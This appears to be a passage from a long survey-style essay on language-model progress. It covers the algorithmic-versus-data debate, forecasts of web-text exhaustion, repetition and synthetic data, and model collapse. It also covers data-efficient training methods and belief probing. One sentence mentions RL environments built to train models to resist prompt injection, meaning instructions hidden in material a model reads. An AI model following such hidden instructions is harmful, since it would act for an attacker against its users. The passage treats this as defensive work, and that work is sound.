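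He gives distillation as an example of how large the gains from data can be. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Such figures overstate the saving because they leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A leading developer can't get the same saving because it has no better model to copy.

Ho also observes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. A steeper scaling line can't explain that, because its advantage grows only when compute does. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

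### Byrnes's sceptical account and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that there has been much less algorithmic progress than these rates suggest, though he says he has never trained a language model and invites corrections. Apart from the Transformer, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of 10 in total, or about 30% a year. That is close to the 24% a year that Patel and Han later measured for model recipes.

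He counts other kinds of progress separately, including better data. Engineers keep finding ways to make training run better on particular chips, but these gains can't compound forever because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Other inventions let models read much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. Because he chose these factors to multiply to 600, they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it. They resemble Patel and Han's results, published seven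 months later, which also gave data the larger share.

Byrnes especially doubts Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. He suspects that it counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips and they sit idle more often, its engineers may work out how to raise their use from 40% back to 60%. Amodei might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although outsiders have already counted the new chips' full power as extra compute. One reader replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which doesn't mean he thinks progress had been that fast for seven years.

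In the most detailed reply, a commenter argued that Byrnes relied too heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who had tested about six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. DeepSeek and Moonshot alone use many others, including the optimizer Muon, which the commenter credits with a twofold gain. A member of the Gundlach team answered that their study stops in 2023 and that many of these methods came later. Byrnes accepted some of the criticism and raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

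The same commenter compared Gopher, from 2021, with two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reaches the same score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or data aimed at the test, so the commenter attributed the gap to algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Gopher is also the oldest of the three, so its greater efficiency is odd evidence for algorithmic progress.

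Other readers objected, more convincingly, that small experiments may miss improvements that help only at scale. If so, Byrnes's tenfold limit could be too low. But such improvements would also fit his view that a few changes account for most of the gain and that compute made them more valuable over time.

### What nobody has measured

The largest gap in this evidence is post-training. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper and both sets of experiments excluded it. The studies based on test scores include some of its effects, but they can't relate these to compute because developers publish almost nothing about how much compute they use for it. Yet post-training and longer reasoning account for most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

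The few available figures are rough. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models brought about the same gain on difficult science and mathematics questions as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. Anthropic once informally put improvement from post-training at 3-fold a year, without explaining the figure.

No one knows whether these gains grow with scale, either. Forethought expects that they do, partly because RL improves small models much less than large ones. But this would be hard to test cleanly, because RL follows several other training stages that each affect the result, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure how well a model applies what it learned to unfamiliar tasks.

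The experiments on data are also incomplete, because Patel and Han compared only public datasets. They did not test text written by paid experts, synthetic data or RL environments. Companies now spend billions of dollars on such data, and its effect on the best models could be much larger or smaller than 12-fold.

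## Whether training data is still scarce

Companies wouldn't spend billions of dollars on data if they had enough. But when Sutskever said the industry had reached "peak data", he meant text from the public web. The examples that companies now pay experts to write are a separate supply, so a shortage of one doesn't imply a shortage of the other.

### How much text there is

The best-known forecast for the public web is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It gave an 80% chance that language models would use up the suitable human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

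To estimate the supply, they started with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each of these numbers, gave 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise poor. From earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10–40% of it without hurting performance. They counted the usable text several times, because a model can learn from more than one pass, and arrived at an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens. If 20% of the text is usable, a middle value, about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct and the rest are repeats.

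The demand estimate averaged two projections. One started from about 10 trillion tokens, typical of the largest training sets in 2024, and extended the past growth of about 2.4-fold a year. The other calculated how much text future computers could process at 20 tokens per weight. Projected supply and demand met in 2028, at a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. With five times as many tokens per weight, the date moved to 2027.

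The same group had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It had assumed that much of this text had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Other researchers then found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on curated collections, and that repeating text did little harm. The group's predicted date moved to 2028 because these findings showed how to make better use of existing text.

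By mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundredth of the level in the forecast. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would take nearly three years to reach the forecast level, so the text would last until about 2029, still within the original range. The AI Index Report 2026 continues to cite that range, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*.

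The training sets that developers disclose have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's size, they would have reached 90 trillion tokens by 2026. The K2 Team used 17 trillion for its largest model and about 22 trillion for its 7-billion-weight model, and much of that was synthetic. The leading companies keep their figures secret and may use far more.

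Open developers train on perhaps a fifth of the text that Epoch AI considers usable. They haven't run out, but each further trillion tokens is likely to be lower in quality than the last. Website owners have also begun to block AI companies from collecting some of the text.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. The researchers also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

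### Filtering text and repeating it

A filter may score pages with a trained classifier, as for UltraFineWeb, or by how well a model predicts their text. Villalobos and colleagues describe one experiment in which keeping only a tenth of the original web text gave the best results, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth.

Filtering training data produced modest gains in two studies. In one, it helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and in the other, it helped about as much as adding 20% more text. Patel and Han found a much larger gain, 12-fold, but they measured the compute saved by six years of improvements to datasets.

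Filtering also makes it harder to increase the quantity of training data. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out that once a developer can identify the best pages, any extra text must come from pages that the filter ranked lower. Enlarging the training set therefore helps less than it did when good and bad pages were mixed together.

The alternative is to use the good pages again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion weights, made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They summarized their results in a formula for effective data:

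D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

Later results show that repeated text loses value faster than the older formula predicts. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as new text. But for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the average value of the repeats fell to half that of new text after about five passes, where the older formula gives 88%. For models trained on 300 tokens per weight, the same drop took about ten passes.

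The best number of passes also depends on whether the developer adds text as the model grows. When Chai and Xiong held the text fixed, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the text grew along with the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds, by mathematical analysis of a much simpler kind of model, that the number of passes nearly as good as fresh text depends on the size of the dataset. Repetition may work differently in fine-tuning, where *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating long worked examples can teach a model more than adding new ones.

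Villalobos and colleagues suggested that once the text runs out, developers could keep the dataset fixed and build larger models, which might bring as much improvement as a further hundredfold increase in compute before the gains stopped. In Chai and Xiong's fitted model, the gains stopped sooner. After five or six passes over the data, any further compute raised the loss, whether it was used for more passes or a larger network. However, their models were small and they used a single training recipe, so methods designed for scarce data may do better.

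Training on the same data four times covers about a year and a half of growth in dataset size at the historical rate, and Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes such repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing Python code into English text was as useful as having up to twice as much text, even on tasks that involved no programming.

### Rewriting text with a model

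A developer can have a model rewrite a page as a tutorial, a quiz or a dialogue instead of repeating it word for word in the training data. The training data then contains the same facts in many wordings, so memorizing any one sentence is less useful to the network being trained. The rewriting model can also spell out steps missing from the original.

*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company Pleias and several universities, takes this approach to an extreme. The researchers started mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned models to write questions about each passage, then answers that include the reasoning. The resulting dataset has nearly 80 billion tokens. A fifth of the questions require a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

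The researchers then used equal compute to train three networks of 600 million weights that differed only in their data. One learned from the generated text, one from educational PDFs, and one from English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times. The two trained on human text needed extra training before they could answer multiple-choice questions. Even after this extra training, the network trained on generated text scored 16–17 points higher than they did on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 points higher on open questions.

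Part of this gain is distillation, because the models that wrote the questions and answers had learned from far more than 58,698 articles and had also trained on a stronger model's answers. The generated text also looks more like a test than Wikipedia does. The suite's models did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, which a small set of articles can't provide.

BeyondWeb, an earlier project that the paper cites, suggests that the rewriting itself also helps. It found diminishing returns from using models with more than about 3 billion parameters to do the rewriting. If the gain came mostly from knowledge stored in the rewriting model, larger models should have kept helping.

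### Model collapse

Training models on text generated by earlier models carries a risk called model collapse. Over several generations, random sampling alone can make the output more uniform and less like human writing.

Suppose a crude model learns from 100 documents, each on a different subject, and writes 100 new ones, each a copy of an original chosen at random. Each copy has a 99% chance of missing a given subject, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average, about 63 subjects remain. The next model learns only from the new documents, so it can't write about the subjects that disappeared. About 47 remain after two rounds and 16 after ten. Eventually every document covers the same subject, even though no model wrote anything false.

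Real models don't copy whole documents, but rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear in a similar way because a limited sample often misses them.

No subject can disappear if every new model trains on the 100 originals as well as the latest 100 copies, because each subject then makes up at least 1 in 200 documents. If the developer also keeps all the earlier copies, each new batch is a smaller part of the collection, so its sampling errors matter less. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the damage. *It's All Training* ties its generated questions to real passages for the same reason.

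Keeping the originals only prevents losses. The collection still covers the same 100 subjects after any number of rounds, so a developer who wants a model to learn something new needs information from somewhere else.

### Tasks that a program can check

An automatic check supplies some of that information by showing which of the model's outputs are correct. Even if a model solves a hard problem only once in five attempts, the developer can keep only the solutions that pass and get a training set that is almost entirely correct. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, finds that such data has filled gaps in mathematics and programming fairly well.

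RL environments put such tasks in a simulated workplace. In May 2025, Redwood Research thought the number of useful environments was limiting RL more than compute was. It expected this to change soon because companies were building new environments quickly.

Experts were still in short supply in 2026. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that human expertise severely limits the work. Some of his environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. He needs people who are very good at such attacks to build these environments, and he can hire only a limited number of them. He warned that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

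### What companies pay for data

Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and it pays its experts about two-thirds of its revenue. *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (CNA, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, double the figure from a year earlier.

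Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers to train AI. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can provide, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) also argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models improve. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his customers' spending supports his claims.

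Companies also buy environments. Shafaq News, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, one reason to buy them is that training a model to use a computer can require working copies of existing websites, which take a lot of routine programming to build.

This spending on data is still small next to spending on compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is about 15 times what Mercor earned from all its customers in the same months. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they would expect companies to spend more on data than on compute if data became the bottleneck, and by that test it is not the bottleneck yet.

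The test is imperfect because developers also use compute to make data. Transformer mentions guesses that this takes about 20% of their compute. If that were true of Anthropic, it would have spent about $1.8 billion generating data in six months, three times Mercor's revenue. Spending can also stay low because there are too few experts to hire. The figures show that developers still find more data worth buying, but we can't tell from them whether the next dollar would be better spent on chips.

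### The human-quality ceiling

Paying experts for training data works only while they are better than the model. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can readily get from people's knowledge or from things people have built. Below the ceiling, a developer can find someone who already has the skill and record their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Above the ceiling, developers have nobody to record, so AI systems have to work out better examples themselves, which takes considerable compute.

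In mathematics, some experts are already close to this point. Bogdan Grechuk of the University of Leicester writes problems for Surge AI, one of Mercor's competitors. Dagens PS reports that he designs problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, which answers them in half an hour.

Forethought expects only a slowdown above the ceiling, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it. People can therefore build environments in which a model learns to outperform them.

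Its second argument is that progress can still accelerate even if working above the ceiling slows it down. Suppose three successive improvements in AI would have taken 18, 12 and 8 months. If working above the ceiling makes each one take 50% longer, they take 27, 18 and 12 months, so each improvement still takes less time than the one before it.

This argument depends on the extra difficulty staying the same. If checking gets harder as the work moves further beyond what people can judge, each improvement may be delayed by a larger factor than the one before. With delay factors of 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, all three improvements would take about 27 months and the acceleration would disappear. This probably won't happen in mathematics, because a proof checker works just as well on a proof that no person could have found. It is a bigger risk in law or management, where a person has to judge the result.

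Forethought adds that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. The 2026 proofs are consistent with this, at least for mathematics.

### Which kinds of data are still short

The quantity of general English text is a weak constraint today. Developers can still collect more, and they can get several times more use from the best pages by repeating or rewriting them. Forethought thinks limited data quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, although the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 suggests that the gains have continued. Text is severely scarce in many other languages. Muennighoff and colleagues give 100 million tokens as a realistic amount of filtered web text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, which is less than Patel's estimate of what one person hears and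 reads by adulthood. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes medical text, mathematics and high-quality code as scarce too.

High-quality data is also scarce, but developers can get more of it. They can pay experts to write it, which works up to the quality that humans can produce. They can also use compute to generate many answers and keep the good ones, which works wherever there is a reliable way to check the answers.

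Gaps in coverage are the hardest shortage to relieve, because somebody has to record the missing work first. Tom Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, a developer would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. Today's training methods also have trouble with such unstructured material. Data for skills like these is still scarce, and even developers with plenty of web text and compute have to collect it one job at a time.

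## How far better training can replace data

Some of the data developers want is scarce, so it matters how much more they could get from the data they already have. The simplest approach is to train a larger network on the same text, but the scaling law limits how much data this can save.

### Making the network larger

With a fixed compute budget, a developer who adds 1% more weights must train on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra weights lower the error from limited size by α percent, and the lost tokens raise the error from limited data by β percent. At the best balance of weights and tokens, these changes cancel out, so the error from limited size equals β/α times the error from limited data.

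An infinitely large network removes the first error, so the second can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss gets worse. Since the second error is B/D^β, the number of tokens can shrink by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a saving of about 8.5-fold, a little below the tenfold figure in Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay. The corrected exponents lower the saving to about sevenfold. The constants A, B and E drop out of the calculation, so errors in them don't affect the result.

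Even if the gap between models and people is only 50,000-fold, the lowest estimate, an 8.5-fold saving would leave a gap of about 6,000-fold. The saving would reach 1,000-fold only if both exponents were about 0.1, far below their estimated values.

The calculation also uses a formula for single passes through fresh text, although developers would repeat text when it is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the formula fits poorly when limited text is repeated. In their experiments, having less text hurt large networks more than small ones, whereas the formula gives the same penalty at every size. The figures of 7 and 8.5 are therefore rough and apply only if the training method stays the same.

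### 200 million tokens and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) at Stanford changed the training method to see how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text but no fixed limit on compute. They trained most of their models on 200 million tokens of web text, roughly the number of words Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

The researchers started with the standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the network. Past a certain point, both made the model worse. A network with 1.4 billion weights had a higher loss than one with 600 million, probably because of overfitting, which means it memorized accidental details of the training text that don't occur elsewhere.

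Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Training keeps restoring the weights that encode patterns found throughout the text, while weights that encode a pattern from a single document get little reinforcement and shrink. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the largest networks was 3.2, about 30 times higher. At the learning rate used for those networks, a weight that the data didn't reinforce would shrink by 10% over 1,000 steps at the usual setting and by 96% at the stronger one.

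With this change, larger networks did better again. Kim and colleagues trained four sizes and fitted a curve to their losses, with N in billions of weights:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, so they took 3.43 as the best loss a single model could reach with unlimited compute. The extrapolation is fairly short, since the curve already gives 3.47 for their largest model.

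Kim and colleagues got still better results from an ensemble. They trained several networks on the same text, with different random starting weights and document orders, and averaged their predictions. Each network memorizes somewhat different chance patterns in the text, and the effects of these partly cancel in the average. The paper also cites a theory that when any one of several clues is enough to make a prediction, a single network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. An ensemble of three 300-million-weight networks beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. In the best large ensembles, the individual networks were a little overfitted, having been trained with twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay.

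To estimate the limit for ensembles, the researchers extrapolated twice, first to infinitely many networks of each size and then to infinitely large networks. They then calculated how much text the standard approach would need to match each result.

| Training method | Lowest loss | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: repeat the text and enlarge the network | 3.75 (measured) | 200 million tokens |
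| One network with strong weight decay | 3.43 (estimated limit) | 2.29 times as much |
| Ensemble of networks with tuned weight decay | 3.17 (estimated limit) | 5.17 times as much |

Without extrapolating to infinite size, the gain from the best single network was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text, and the gain from an ensemble of five large networks was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much. These figures are safer than the extrapolated ones, in which small errors in one fitted curve carry over to the next.

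### Fitting an ensemble into one model

Running an ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much compute as running one. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute with distillation. They used an ensemble of eight networks, each with 300 million weights, to generate new text, then trained a single new network, also with 300 million weights, on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens.

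The best ordinary network of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the distilled network 3.36. One small network therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distillation usually transfers knowledge from a model trained on more data, but here the ensemble was trained on the same 200 million tokens.

The method even worked with a single network as the teacher. A new network of the same size, trained on the original text and the teacher's output, did clearly better than the teacher. One proposed explanation is that the new network combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, and so acts like a small ensemble.

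In a more practical test, the researchers gave an existing 3-billion-weight Llama model further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same dataset averaged 39.2%. But the model with more data used the dataset's original training settings. On the 4 billion tokens, reducing the batch size (the amount of text processed before each weight adjustment) was enough to raise the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the apparent reduction in data came from better settings.

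### The Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this problem into an open contest. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss on text held back from training. The main track has almost no limit on compute. Q Labs argues that contests that reward fast training rule out methods that learn more but take longer.

In March 2026, three weeks after the contest began, Q Labs reported that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-weight models, with 18 billion weights in total, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Besides averaging the models' predictions, the entry ran some of each model's middle layers several times, which adds computation but not weights.

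The tenfold figure is based on a reference curve in *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), the lab's paper on a later method. The curve gives the loss of a simple model trained in a single pass on different amounts of text. Reading other results off the same curve shows where the saving in data comes from.

| What learned from the 100 million tokens | Loss | Text the reference model would need |
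|---|---|---|
| Reference model, one pass | 4.73 | 100 million tokens |
| One 1.8-billion-weight model, one pass | 3.80 | 230 million |
| The same model, four passes | 3.37 | 400 million |
| Best single model trained within an hour, by late April | 3.20 | 610 million |
| Ensemble of eight models, 32 passes each | 3.05 | 1 billion |
| The q0 method, 960 passes in total | 2.99 | 1.29 billion |

A single model trained for four passes already gives a fourfold saving, and more than half of that comes from an improved model design on the first pass. The reference model is therefore weak. With the improved design, it would probably need less than a billion tokens to match the ensemble, so "tenfold" overstates what ensembles add. Kim and colleagues' smaller figures are more informative because their baseline is a standard method that already repeats the text.

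The q0 method reduces the compute needed for an ensemble by taking many members from one training run. It raises the learning rate to push the network away from its current solution, lowers it again so that the network settles on a new one, and saves a copy. Later copies also train to match the previous copy's predictions. Those predictions contain more information than the text alone, because where the text has only "rug", the previous copy might also give some probability to "carpet" and "floor". With 56 passes in total, the method matched the eight-model ensemble, which took 256 passes.

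Progress has slowed since March. The gain from the contest's first entry was equivalent to having almost 4 times as much text, and the March ensemble raised that to 10 times. By June, Mandal and colleagues had reached 12.9 times. Most of their results come from one training run per setting, but they found that repeated runs usually differed very little.

### Diffusion language models

A standard language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so every pass through a document trains it on the same predictions. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. A sequence of 10 tokens has 10 next-token predictions but 1,024 ways to choose which tokens to hide, so the model rarely sees repeated text in the same form twice.

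Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that diffusion models learn more than standard models when text is scarce. A diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as a standard model trained on 1.5 billion. In another run, a diffusion model made 480 passes through a billion tokens and scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, compared with 41% for the standard model.

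To do this, diffusion models used over 100 times as much training compute, mostly for additional passes over the data. In a small test, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) found that the same number of training steps took only 4.7% longer with diffusion. The standard model had begun to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000.

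But the comparison may have been unfair to standard models. In earlier studies, both kinds of model used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for repeated text. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens, using networks with 257 million weights. At the usual setting, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the standard model's 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's loss, so the two models were about equal.

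*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It traces most of the advantage to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that standard models can match it with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Ni and colleagues had found that neither dropout nor hiding tokens closed the gap for standard models, but they tested the two separately and mainly measured test scores, which can keep rising after the loss gets worse. The disagreement is not fully settled, though the later evidence suggests that diffusion itself contributes little.

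Hiding tokens is still useful in standard models. When Xu and colleagues added it to strong weight decay, the model improved about as much as it would have from training on 1.3 times as much text. Hiding tokens roughly doubles the computation per training step but doesn't increase the computation needed to run the model.

### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge limits training data to the amount of language a child might encounter. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best model on 10 million or 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that entrants may make up to ten passes through the text and use unlimited compute.

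The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track also learned by filling in hidden words, and its training program adjusted which words to hide as the model improved. Other strong entries combined next-word prediction with filling in hidden words, or used a form of diffusion. Like the work on diffusion, these results suggest that varying the training task is a good way to reuse scarce text.

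BabyLM is less informative about whether such models could match a person. Its main tests concern grammar, for example whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a similar incorrect one. A child who has heard 100 million words can also hold a conversation, follow a new rule in a game and explain why a friend is upset. A good BabyLM score shows that a model can learn grammar from far less text than frontier models use, but it is weak evidence of those other abilities.

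### What the savings cost at large scale

The March Slowrun entry took about 44 hours on two machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. By Q Labs' figures, that is nearly 9,000 times the compute of a single pass with its reference model. At the price Q Labs gives for an earlier run, the chip time would cost about $1,300. That is cheap for an experiment, but increasing compute by the same multiple would be a far larger expense for a developer training on trillions of tokens.

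Kim and colleagues' largest networks had 7 weights for every token of text, while the K2 Team's 375-billion-weight model has about one for every 40 tokens. Matching Kim and colleagues' ratio on the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion tokens would require networks with about 100 trillion weights. Training five of them for 16 passes over that text would take roughly 8 × 10^29 FLOP, or 1,500 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will not reach that level for four or five years.

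Small datasets need much less compute. If the networks grow in proportion to the text, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 10 billion tokens of scarce material, such as medical text or code in an uncommon programming language, the same recipe would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Developers are therefore most likely to use these methods where good data is scarcest. When Ni and colleagues made about 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python code, the diffusion model again overtook the standard one.

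It isn't clear that the savings stay as large with more text. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss fell at nearly the same rate for all three methods as the text grew. If that continues, ensembles will reduce the text needed by the same factor at any scale. But the K2 Team's dataset is almost 10,000 times larger than the largest they tested, and Q Labs calls the behavior at scale an open question. Diffusion also needs steadily more compute to overtake the standard method as the dataset grows, according to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025).

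Better training settings should at least let developers repeat text more than the results on repetition suggested. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that strong weight decay removes about 70% of the penalty for repeating text. Beyond a certain compute budget, it still recommends a larger network rather than more passes through the same text.

### Whether these gains favor algorithms or compute

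Weight decay, ensembles and hidden tokens all count as algorithmic progress under Millidge's split between algorithms and data. They are also evidence against Jack Morris's claim that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it, or at least against the idea that models are near that limit. Models trained on the same 100 million tokens reached losses ranging from 4.73 down to 2.99.

Researchers found these gains quickly, mostly with old ideas. The best weight decay was 30 times the usual value, and using it helped about as much as doubling the training text. These quick gains suggest that few people had tried hard to save data, since until recently it was easier to collect more. More savings of this kind probably remain.

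People who favor scaling can also cite these results as support, because the methods use more compute to make up for limited data. A developer with enough chips could get several times more out of a scarce dataset without inventing a new kind of learner. None of the methods requires a model to hold beliefs or notice contradictions.

But these savings can't always be multiplied together. Kim and colleagues' factor of 5.17 already includes the gain from infinitely large networks, so it can't be combined with the factor of 7 or 8.5 from the scaling law. Even the Slowrun's factor of 12.9 would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap with people to about 4,000-fold. Known methods can relieve a moderate shortage of data, but learning from as little data as a person does would take a much larger change in the algorithm. These experiments don't show whether belief revision would be that change.

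## Whether current models hold beliefs and can revise them

People who want a new learning algorithm overstate their case when they argue that current methods cannot make a model hold beliefs, notice conflicts between them and revise them. Researchers have now tested much of that claim.

### What would count as a belief

A model that answers "350°F" when asked how hot an oven should be for a cake might only be repeating a common phrase. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore test whether the model uses 350°F when nobody has asked for the temperature, such as when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. They also test whether the model keeps the belief after arguing with another model, and whether its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, resemble those for facts it learned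 in training.

A model that revises a belief should also revise whatever depends on it. If it learns that the right temperature is 450°F, it should change the oven code and the maintenance estimate too, and leave unrelated beliefs alone. The change should be as large as the evidence warrants, and it has to last for the model to benefit from it later.

How long a revision lasts depends on whether the belief is in the model's weights or in the prompt. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but answers correctly once the prompt says he lived from 1889 to 1977. The same weights give different answers because the prompt supplies a belief that the model could not get from its weights alone.

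| Where the belief sits | What can change it | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | More training, or a direct edit | Until someone trains or edits the model again |
| Activations that depend on the prompt | New text in the prompt | While that text stays in the prompt |
| Text the model writes, such as its reasoning or notes in a file | A correction that the model writes | For the session, or for as long as the file exists and software puts it back in the prompt |

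A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can change its answer completely in one conversation and begin the next with the old belief. Fast weights, which Hinton thinks models lack, would add a form of memory between the prompt and the permanent weights.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers look for beliefs inside a network using a linear probe. This is a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results to estimate something, such as the probability that a statement is true. They choose the numbers using some examples and test the formula on others. If its estimates are still accurate, the activations contain information about what is being estimated.

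The cleanest tests use text from a source that the researchers fully understand. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a machine that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading in the middle has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. If the first digit they see is a 0, there is a two-in-three chance that it was the fixed 0 and a one-in-three chance that it was the random digit. If the next digit is also a 0, the first must have been random, so a 1 comes next.

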